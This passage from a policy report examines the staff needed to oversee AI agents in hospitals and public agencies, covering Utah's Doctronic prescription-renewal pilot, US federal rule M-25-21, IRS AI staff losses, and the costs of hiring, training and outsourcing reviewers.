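- Privacy and security staff control which records the agent can open and what leaves the building.

The European framework paper would add employee representatives, quality managers and the people who will use the system. It allows one person to fill several roles, which is how most hospitals will cover them all. The paper is based on workshops and its authors' views, so it is better evidence of who wants to be consulted than of which team catches the most errors.

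Few published estimates exist of the time it takes to govern one tool. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that checking the reliability and fairness of two predictive models at Stanford took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours per model. At that rate, a hospital checking 20 tools each year would need around 1,150 hours, or roughly one full-time employee at 5.5 productive hours a day.

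An agent would probably take longer to check, because someone has to examine its actions as well as its answers. That work continues after launch. If an agent answers 300 patient messages a day and a nurse rereads 5% of them at 4 minutes each, the rereading takes an hour of nursing time every day.

A hospital can hire an analyst, but the hours clinicians spend on oversight usually have to come out of patient care. A committee of eight people who each spend an hour a month meeting and another hour preparing takes 192 hours a year. Two doctors on it would spend 48 of those hours, enough time for 144 twenty-minute appointments. Unless the hospital pays someone to cover those appointments, the doctors will tend to prepare in the evening or skip the preparation.

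### The shortfall by type of hospital

The best national figures come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. They concern predictive AI built into the health record, so they don't show how many hospitals use agents. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* puts overall use at 71%, up from about 66% a year earlier, with large differences between types of hospital:

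| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 80% of other hospitals |
| Rural | 56% | 81% of urban hospitals |
| Independent | 37% | 86% of hospitals in a larger system |

The widest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a system. This suggests that having a parent organisation matters more than location, perhaps because the parent can choose, test and monitor a tool once for all its hospitals. But rural hospitals are often independent, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

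Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after launch. Using survey data from 2023, Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them on their own data for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. The first set of figures is more recent, but it may include lighter checks than tests on local patients, so it doesn't prove that hospitals now test much more.

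A hospital that uses no AI doesn't need anyone to oversee it, so low adoption isn't itself a staffing gap. But a hospital can quickly develop one when a vendor adds AI features to software it already has.

North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Vermont, set up an AI committee after its doctors asked in early 2025 whether patients should consent to an AI scribe (Batchelder and Dale, 2026, *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*). The committee includes clinicians, IT and informatics staff, operations managers, compliance staff and a medical ethicist. Its members range from AI enthusiasts to people who had hardly used AI before.

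Anyone who wants a tool must fill in a form stating its owner, the data it uses, the expected benefit and how people will oversee it. Vendors answer a questionnaire about validation, bias and model maintenance. Administrative tools get a faster review if they play no part in patient care. After approval, the owner reports results to the committee, which re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades. The hospital has no chief AI officer or data science department.

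The arrangement looks sensible and cheap enough for other small hospitals to copy. But the consultancy Symphonic sponsored the article, and Symphonic's founder wrote it with a co-chair of the committee. Batchelder and Dale don't report how many tools the committee has reviewed or rejected, how many hours the work takes, or whether the committee has caught a fault.

The process also depends heavily on vendors' answers, since no committee member is described as a data analyst who could test a tool on the hospital's own patients. The committee's workload will probably jump in spring 2027, when the hospital switches to Epic, a widely used record system with many AI features.

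### How Utah planned to reduce doctors' review

A hospital might try to save clinicians' time by having them check all of an agent's work at first and less of it later. Utah is testing this approach with an agent made by Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions online. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The agent then looks for a more recent prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If it finds no apparent problems, it can send a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

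The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three stages of review:

| Stage | What doctors check | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

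Doctronic's own doctors check the agent's work, and the company reports to the state every month. The agent refers complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

Accounts of the stages differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, also gives 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 decisions for each class of drug. The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, so with 250 patients in total, doctors might never check a renewal for some of the drugs. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 decisions in each would mean 2,250 checks.

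Doctors were still authorising every renewal seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although Fortune (2026) reported in January that the agent was prescribing without a doctor's oversight. Over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the case if the first wanted more information. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors thought 31% of the agent's escalations on clinical grounds were overly cautious.

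The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

These are encouraging early results for routine renewals, but they don't establish that the agent is safe without a doctor. Even if all 250 patients in the first stage had received a safe renewal, the true rate of unsafe ones could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The doctors also judged each case on the information the agent had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it never asked about. And they worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

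In Utah's second pilot, an agent from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement between the agent and doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed, but its review plan lists agreement as a benchmark without setting a minimum.

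A stricter pass mark may not make the check any better. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, doctors in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, an agent can reach 98% agreement only if its reviewers defer to it. The company would then benefit from the automation bias that the review should guard against. Planted errors, such as a renewal for a patient taking a second drug that reacts badly with the first, would test both the agent and the doctors better.

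Doctronic also plans to use the results to change the agent. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates. That would save doctors' time, but the renewals checked in the first stage would have come from a more cautious agent than the one in use. A hospital that does something similar should return to full review for a while after each such change.

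The business model depends on reducing review. Medical Economics reported that patients paid $4 a renewal, which Doctronic said covered identity checks and medical records. If a doctor costs $120 an hour, $4 would pay for only two minutes of review, even with no other expenses.

Doctors' organisations objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal-medicine doctors, also urged the board to press for physician oversight. These groups have an interest in keeping prescribing in doctors' hands, but their concern about supervision was reasonable. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that five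 AI specialists oversaw the pilot and none was a doctor.

The state has since formed a working group with the board and lists several clinicians among its healthcare advisers. It has also removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements on access to patients' health records. In its slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, so the regulator also seems short of reviewers.

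In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In one, an agent writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Reviewers of those prescriptions need to judge a diagnosis, whereas a renewal starts from one that another clinician has already made.

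Under Utah's draft law, the second and third stages of the Doctronic pilot would not count as meaningful review, because doctors would check afterward or look only at a sample. The agent could continue only under a special agreement with the state, like the one it has now. That rule may be too strict for a 90-day supply of a blood-pressure drug, because a doctor who spots a problem the next day can still keep the patient from taking most of the doses. The rule makes more sense for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a patient home from the emergency department.

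### Whether agents save clinicians time

Doctronic makes a reasonable case in its proposal that clinicians need relief. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary-care doctors in at least some areas, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. An agent that asks every patient about side effects might check for them more thoroughly than a busy doctor. The agent should be compared with how clinicians handle renewals now, including their mistakes and delays.

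The time saved depends almost entirely on how many of the agent's decisions doctors stop checking. Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 renewal requests a month and each takes a doctor 5 minutes, whether they decide it or check the agent's decision. Checking every decision takes 83 hours, the same as working without an agent. If the agent escalates 28% of requests and doctors check 10% of the rest, the total falls to about 29 hours. The clinic saves 54 hours because no doctor looks at the other 648 renewals. If four of the 720 renewals the agent approved were dangerous, the 10% sample would have only about a 34% chance of including at least one.

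A quicker check could save time without giving up review, but the evidence is mixed. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors by Lukac and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025), one AI scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, while another made no clear difference. In a 2024 study of AI-drafted replies to patients, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors spent 22% longer reading messages and no less time replying. The replies were also 18% longer, which may have been good for patients.

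Doctors can also miss more errors when they review faster. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them.

Staff also need time to learn the system before it can save them time. The European framework paper lists a higher workload among the possible effects of AI and notes that staff shortages limit the time for training. Hospitals with the worst shortages may therefore have the least time to train staff, even though they need the help most.

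Some of the work can be eliminated without an agent. Since May 2026, Utah has allowed refills of non-controlled prescriptions for up to two years (Sheard and Harvey, 2026, *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter*). Longer prescriptions need fewer renewals and leave nothing for a doctor to check in between, but clinicians also have fewer chances to notice a side effect.

The safest savings for a hospital short of clinicians are probably in work that other staff can check, such as billing and routine scheduling. Hospitals already seem to be moving in that direction with predictive AI. The American Hospital Association reports that the use of predictive AI rose by 25 percentage points for billing and 16 for scheduling between 2023 and 2024, while its use for treatment recommendations remained relatively low.

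## Staffing agent oversight in government

Public agencies have less low-risk clerical work to hand over to AI agents than one might expect from the amount of paperwork they handle, because a routine decision in a benefits or tax office can leave someone without an income. When agencies look for people to check these decisions, they also have to follow rules on records, pay and hiring that most banks and private hospitals don't face.

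### Appeals, records, pay and politics

Someone who loses a benefit can usually appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. Suppose an agent helps an agency refuse 40,000 claims a year, 5% of the refused claimants appeal, and each appeal takes three hours. The appeals would take 6,000 hours a year, or the work of five or six people at 5.5 productive hours a day. These reviewers must be able to decide a claim without the agent, or the appeal will only repeat the agent's reasoning. Appeals can't replace earlier checks, because some people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

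Agencies must keep records of public business and often have to release them on request. In August 2026 the US National Archives advised agencies on which AI material to keep. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that no single approach suits every case. AI used for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). That would presumably cover an employee who has a chatbot tidy up private notes, but presumably not an agent's log of why it stopped a payment. Someone has to make that judgement for each tool and make sure the software keeps the right material, so a public agency needs its records officer on the oversight team.

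Federal managers have less room than banks to raise pay when they can't find an AI tester, because they mostly have to stay within pay grades that apply across the government. Contractors fill some of the gaps, but they leave when the contract ends, and the agency still needs employees who can judge their work.

Hiring also depends on elections and annual budgets, so an agency can lose a trained oversight team for reasons unrelated to how well the team worked. In 2025 the Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees (Government Executive, *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*, 2026). By June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, was recruiting again. It promoted job websites for students, postings shared between agencies and technology fellowships, all of which the Biden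 administration had also used (Newhouse, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, 2026).

### What US federal agencies must do

The main US rules are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The rules bind federal agencies but not the states, which run many benefit programmes.

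The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that meets this definition is high-impact even with a human in the loop. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud in government services or screening job applicants, among other uses.

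| What the agency must do for high-impact AI | Who it needs |
|---|---|
| Test the system before use and monitor it afterwards | Testers, and people who periodically review its work |
| Assess its likely effects, with an independent review | A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing it |
| Accept the remaining risk | An official who signs for it |
| Train and assess the people who act on its output | Trainers who know this particular system |
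| Provide suitable human oversight | People with the time and authority to intervene |
| Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Caseworkers who can decide the case again |

Only the independent reviewer and the official who signs in the right-hand column come directly from the memorandum. The other entries in that column are what an agency would need in practice.

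Vought uses "operators" to mean people who interpret the AI's output and act on it, so the training requirement also covers reviewers. The training must be periodic and specific to the system and how staff use it, so a general AI course isn't enough. The memorandum doesn't set a number of training hours, a pass mark or a ratio of staff to cases.

Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, and in the largest agencies that officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. The officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB. Officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of individual systems. This puts the decision close to people who know the work, but a fairly junior official may have to refuse to accept the risk of a project that the agency's leaders want.

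Vought says oversight has to suit the use and agencies should add a fail-safe where practicable, but doesn't require a person to approve every action. A footnote gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately, so waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. The agency must still decide how people will oversee it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. It reported that six had, including the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs and the State Department. Some agencies had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appear to have missed the deadline.

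Reclassifying a system as not high-impact can be correct, but it also removes the duty to train and assess the people who use it. OPM's August 2026 memo on AI in federal hiring advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That seems reasonable if a recruiter reads every application, but if the recruiter reads only the twenty that the software ranks highest, the ranking is in practice the main reason everyone else is rejected.

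Pilots are exempt too if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the safeguards where feasible. An agency that kept extending a pilot could postpone most of the staffing duties without asking for a waiver.

### How the UK compares

UK data protection law gives people safeguards when a significant decision about them is fully automated, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Like M-25-21, neither specifies how many people are needed.

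The UK's main difficulty has been recruiting specialists. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI and about 70% described skills as a barrier to using it. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who question officials about such findings, reported that around half of the civil service's advertised digital and data roles went unfilled in 2024. These figures cover digital work and AI in general and predate most agents in use today.

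Better pay or a different job description might help a UK department that can't fill a post at civil service pay. The US government already had many of the specialists but let them go, so its agencies first need permission to hire. Both countries also have incomplete lists of the AI they use. By January 2025, UK departments had published only 33 entries under a transparency standard for algorithms.

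### What happened at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has the best-documented loss of AI staff of any public agency. The evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In June 2025 the IRS's internal list had 126 active uses of AI, 77 of them still in development. The agency had reported 10 uses in August 2022. Few of the 126 appear to be agents. A typical compliance model gives a tax return a risk score, and an official decides whether to audit it. GAO reports that the agency's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million the year before.

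Between January and May 2025 the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of the unit's staff. Most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. Some retired or resigned, and the agency put others on long-term leave. It dismissed some, including experts with considerable AI experience, because they were still on probation. The IRS later rehired some of the dismissed staff, but moved many of them to other work because colleagues elsewhere in the unit had left.

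The 10% figure understates the damage to oversight, because other teams lost far more:

- The team that governs AI across the agency lost over three-quarters of its employees and contractors.
- A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and two support contracts, and the officer paused or suspended its work on 10 of 11 projects.
- The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved a contract.
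- Three directors of groups that supported AI resigned, and the IRS put its IT department's chief of AI on leave.

The IRS could not easily replace these people. It was under an indefinite hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed one new employee for every four who left. The freeze also stopped it from using a faster procedure for hiring data scientists. GAO found that the agency hadn't identified the AI skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps. An official responsible for workforce planning said strategic plans had to come first. Meanwhile, managers relied on training existing staff, which GAO expects to close some but not all of the gaps.

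The IRS still planned to use more AI. In August 2025 the chief information officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told IT organisations to build approved AI tools into their work immediately. GAO warned that if the IRS lacked enough staff, it risked deploying AI systems without being able to ensure that people used them responsibly.

The agency also lacked a full list of its AI. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the list's entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. The list omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Some officials hadn't realised that the rules covered contracted AI. The agency also listed three uses of one model as a single use. The model was built to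 choose tax returns for research audits, but two business units now also used it to choose ordinary audits. Choosing returns for research carries different risks from choosing them for suspected underpayment, so these uses should be assessed separately.

The IRS had suspended its quality checks on the list in early 2025 for lack of staff. Even at four hours per entry, checking all 126 would take about 500 hours, or less than half of one person's working year. Suspending the checks therefore saved little compared with the tens of millions of dollars a year the agency spends on AI. But its governance team has lost over three-quarters of its people and has to drop some work, and an incomplete list causes no immediate trouble.

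The cuts could also make the AI worse, because IRS models are trained on the results of past audits and fewer enforcement staff means fewer audits. One model for choosing returns to audit may never be used, because there may be nobody to carry out the audits.

GAO's findings show lost capacity and higher risk, and don't measure how many taxpayers got a wrong decision as a result. It made eight recommendations to the IRS:

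1. Identify the AI skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps.
2. Check the quality of every entry on its AI list.
3. Complete the internal guidance for people who fill in and check the list.
4. Make clear that contracted and sensitive law enforcement AI belongs on the list.
5. Find all existing contracts that involve AI and tell those responsible about the rules.
6. Get business units to coordinate and share resources.
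7. Require each AI project to report how it serves the agency's goals.
8. Set performance measures and require projects to report results.

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. In February 2026, while GAO's draft was with the agency for comment, the IRS published a new AI policy. It clarified the rules on contracted and sensitive AI, and brought back a panel of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers to review high-impact uses independently. The panel is an improvement if its members have time for the work, but the policy adds this task without adding staff. In April GAO still listed all eight recommendations as open, including the workforce plan, and expected an update from the IRS in the autumn.

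### Whether agencies can still keep a human in the loop

At a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would let agents do the work and report back. Another federal official took a different position that month.

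Rojas's conditions were that an agent should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and that the agency should have a good risk management framework, have analysed its networks, and keep a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones. The agency should also monitor its networks and tools continuously on "zero trust" principles, under which software checks every access request, even from inside the agency.

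Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and said AI's threat to security is real. Phogat compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens.

Rojas would be right if tight permissions limited the worst an agent could do and monitoring could catch the remaining problems before they did much harm. This is plausible for IT work, because software can detect an agent that suddenly opens thousands of files. It is much less plausible for an agent that decides farm loans, since a wrong refusal can use the same permissions and produce the same network traffic as a correct one. Monitoring also requires people to answer the alarms, and an agency that can't staff approvals during the day may struggle to keep even one person on duty at night.

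Phogat is right only if human reviewers have enough time to check the agent's work and catch a good share of its errors. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that they would, particularly the one in which few testers refused a dangerous command. The comparison with a gun supports making someone responsible for the agent, but an official can be responsible without approving each action. If reviewers approve whatever they see, the agency can blame them for errors but is no safer.

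Rojas and Phogat could both be right about different actions. Suppose an agent that maintains an agency's computers takes 5,000 actions a day. Approving them all, at two minutes each, would take about 30 people a day, which few agencies could justify. If only 50 of the actions are hard to undo, two people could review those at ten minutes each. The agency would then use Phogat's approach for these 50 actions and Rojas's for the other 99%. Experienced staff, like those the IRS lost, would first have to sort the actions correctly.

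M-25-21 would allow such a split in many cases, because it calls for suitable oversight. But being unable to afford to review everything doesn't show that the agent is safe without review. If high-impact AI doesn't meet the minimum safeguards, the agency must stop using it unless it has an exemption or waiver.

### Hiring and training programmes

The government's largest response has been the US Tech Force, a two-year programme that brings engineers into agencies. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the programme had taken on about 500 engineers by November 2026. That is one for every 40 technology and data staff pushed out in 2025. The comparison is rough because the people who left did many kinds of work, but the programme is clearly far from replacing them. If its engineers leave after two years, agencies will have to keep training newcomers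 on systems that may run for a decade.

In August 2026 OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33% of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). It then issued a recruitment plan for 2026 to 2028 (Federal News Network, 2026, *OPM issues new strategic plan for hiring at federal agencies*). The US Digital Corps graduated its largest class of fellows in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

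Young engineers can build test software and configure agents, but few could review an agent's decisions on tax or benefits. Agencies already employ people who can do this review, and Newhouse (2026) reports in *Agencies look to AI to improve hiring and build workforce skills* that agency personnel chiefs have stressed the need to improve the skills of mid-career staff.

Recruiters also need to know which jobs to fill. GAO found that the Defense Department had identified some occupations that do AI work but hadn't defined its AI workforce as a whole. According to FEDweek, the remaining steps had no timetable and nobody was responsible for them. The department therefore couldn't determine which posts require AI skills or how many people it would need. It generally agreed with GAO's recommendations. In June 2026 it started War Force, its own recruiting drive under Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon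 launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). If the department still hasn't defined its AI workforce, it will find it hard to tell whether the drive is filling the right gaps.

Some agencies have changed training or jobs instead. New foreign service officers at the State Department now take an "SI module", short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Will reports that it covers the rules, the available tools and how not to use them. The module gives diplomats useful AI literacy, but nothing suggests it prepares them to catch an agent's errors.

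The Library of Congress has created a role called "AI ops" to do the operational work when other employees build AI tools on its platforms. The role resembles the operator's job described earlier, and it lets librarians experiment without running the software themselves. The library often gets more proposals than it can support, so one such role may not be enough.

These programmes report how many people they recruited and how many graduated. The State Department's only figure is an official's estimate that its chatbot saves staff an average of about two hours a week, which measures productivity. None of the programmes appears to have measured whether its people catch more of an AI system's errors. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by checking how many of the same set of planted errors staff catch before and after the training.

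### Skills for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they need people who can judge it before signing a contract. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five agencies examined said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. GAO looked closely at 13 purchases in four of the agencies. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it shows what goes wrong at each stage:

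| Stage | What the agency needs someone to do | What happened without enough expertise or the right terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | Decide what the system must do and what data it needs | The General Services Administration (GSA) bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot it hadn't asked for |
| Choosing a supplier | Tell a strong bid from a weak one | Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for a system that supports benefits decisions |
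| Agreeing terms | Secure rights to data and testing | The federal disaster agency couldn't share one system's results with state partners, and couldn't make another supplier test its product after the award |
| After the contract | Check the supplier's work | Homeland Security lacked data scientists and cybersecurity experts for a threat-detection system, and tasks ran late |

The chatbot may well be useful, but AI that comes bundled with other software can create an oversight job that nobody planned for, as it can in hospitals.

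The contract also determines which of the supplier's records auditors can see, so an agency needs someone on its negotiating team who knows how to test AI agents, even if that person spends only a few days on the contract.

OMB asks agencies to form mixed teams for AI purchases and to share what they learn. GAO found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA weren't systematically collecting these lessons, partly because their policies didn't require it. It recommended that all four start doing so, and they agreed. Writing down lessons is an easy way to spread scarce expertise, but someone needs enough technical knowledge to recognise which lessons matter.

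GSA issued a standard contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause saves each agency from writing its own, but someone still has to check whether the supplier complies.

### Whether public auditors are gaining or losing staff

GAO is building its own ability to audit AI. Under GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, its training centre is developing courses to teach all staff basic AI literacy, including how to audit other agencies' use of AI. Staff on such audits already share methods through an internal network set up in 2023. GAO also restored the post of chief technology officer in June and has asked for money to attract people with scientific and technical expertise.

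The strategy keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions in GAO's work and requires people to review AI-generated material before it is used in an audit. It doesn't give the number of staff who can test an AI system, or the number GAO needs. Senior officials still have to help identify those needs, the same task GAO set the IRS in March. GAO rates its workforce preparation as "developing", the middle of three levels. The direction is encouraging, but teaching everyone basic AI literacy won't produce the specialists who can rerun an agent's decisions.

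Oversight by inspectors general, the auditors and investigators inside each large agency, seems to be weakening. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, those in Cabinet departments produced on average 6% fewer audits and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, as reported by Government Executive. The drop doesn't prove that the offices lost AI specialists, or even staff, because a few long, difficult investigations could also lower the total.

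Still, an inspector general's office that is producing fewer ordinary audits is unlikely to have people free to learn how to test agents. This matters because inspectors general work inside the agencies and are better placed than GAO to examine an agent while it is still making the decisions under review. GAO can examine only a few agencies' AI in depth each year, and its IRS report relied largely on an AI list from June 2025, nine months before publication. An agency can change an agent many times in that period.

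## Choosing between hiring, training, sharing, outsourcing and restricting the agent

An agency that has lost its AI testers, or a clinic that never had any, can respond in five ways. It can hire people, train the staff it has, share specialists with similar organisations, pay an outside firm, or give the agent less to do. No study seems to have compared the five, so these costs and times are rough estimates:

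| Remedy | Main cost | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Specialists' salaries, often above $100,000 | Months to recruit, then up to a year or more to learn the work |
| Training | Wages during training, about $5,000 for an experienced clerk | Weeks for experienced staff, months for recruits |
| Sharing | A fee, plus staff time to supply data | Weeks if a service exists, years if someone has to build it |
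| Outsourcing | A fee, plus employees who can check the supplier | Weeks to months, much of it spent on the contract |
| Restricting | Part of what the agent would have saved | Days |

### Hiring specialists

Official pay statistics have no category for people who oversee AI agents, but some existing occupations come close. The US medians below are for May 2025. Most come from three Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Customer Service Representatives*, *Financial Examiners* and *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the figure for data scientists comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. The last figure comes from *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), which reports an international survey by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff.

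| Role | Nearest occupation | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk whose work the agent takes over | Customer service representative | $44,770 |
| Experienced reviewer | Claims adjuster, examiner or investigator | $78,000 |
| Auditor | Accountant or auditor | $83,680 |
| Regulator's examiner | Financial examiner | $94,160 |
| Engineer or validator | Data scientist | $120,230 |
| Governance lead | AI governance specialist | $151,800 |

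Employers usually pay more for AI skills. An analysis by the labour-market data firm Lightcast, cited by CBS News, found that job advertisements mentioning AI skills offered 28% more pay than similar ones that didn't. In IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), people with the association's AI governance certificate earned 26% more than people with no certificate. The IAPP sells that certificate, and senior people may be more likely to hold one, so the gap doesn't show how much the certificate itself raises pay.

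According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 98% of organisations expected to need more staff for AI governance, and on average they planned to give the work to 9.8 people within a year, but only 8% were recruiting. Part of the reason, according to the report, is that companies tend to assign the work to existing employees first and hire managers later.

Those employees may have little time to spare. Privacy staff are the most common choice for extra AI duties, and ISACA found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Dedicated jobs are growing from a small base. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025, a figure that IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation* attributes to a McKinsey survey.

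Job advertisements are a firmer measure. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of a job site, searched AI-related job advertisements in 22 countries for phrases such as "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, 0.9% of the advertisements contained such a phrase, and in US banking and finance 2.3% did. The search would miss a bank that advertises for a disputes clerk and has that person check an agent's refunds, so it probably measures demand for governance specialists better than demand for reviewers.

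Employers don't seem to be raising pay much for these specialists yet. In Barclay Simpson's *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026), a recruiter's survey, most planned pay rises were between 1% and 4%. But candidates for AI jobs in general are scarce. PropertyCasualty360's *Hiring demand for AI skills outpaces candidate interest* (2026) reports Indeed data showing that AI jobs attracted less than 1% of searches in early 2026, while nearly 5% of advertisements mentioned AI. Indeed used a broader list of keywords for the advertisements, which exaggerates the gap.

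The supply of computing graduates is likely to shrink. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that US enrolment in computer and information science fell this autumn by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. The drop at four-year colleges amounts to roughly 75,000 students, based on the about 606,000 undergraduates enrolled a year earlier (National Student Clearinghouse, *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, 2026).

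Most of those missing students would have graduated between 2027 and 2030, so their absence can't explain a shortage today. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that entry-level hiring has slowed, so junior software engineers may be easier to find for now. Validators will probably stay scarce. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* projects 34% growth in data scientist jobs between 2024 and 2034, and banks will compete with every other industry for the same people.

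Enrolment in health subjects, by contrast, rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges. Hospitals may therefore find future reviewers more easily than future engineers.

Government pays less than other employers for some of these jobs but more for others. *Public sector faces talent challenge as digital governance salaries surge* (Horton, 2025) reports that government pays less than any other sector for privacy and AI governance work. Yet federal financial examiners earn a median of $151,360, compared with $80,240 for those who work for banks and other lenders. Several federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, which a benefits office generally can't do.

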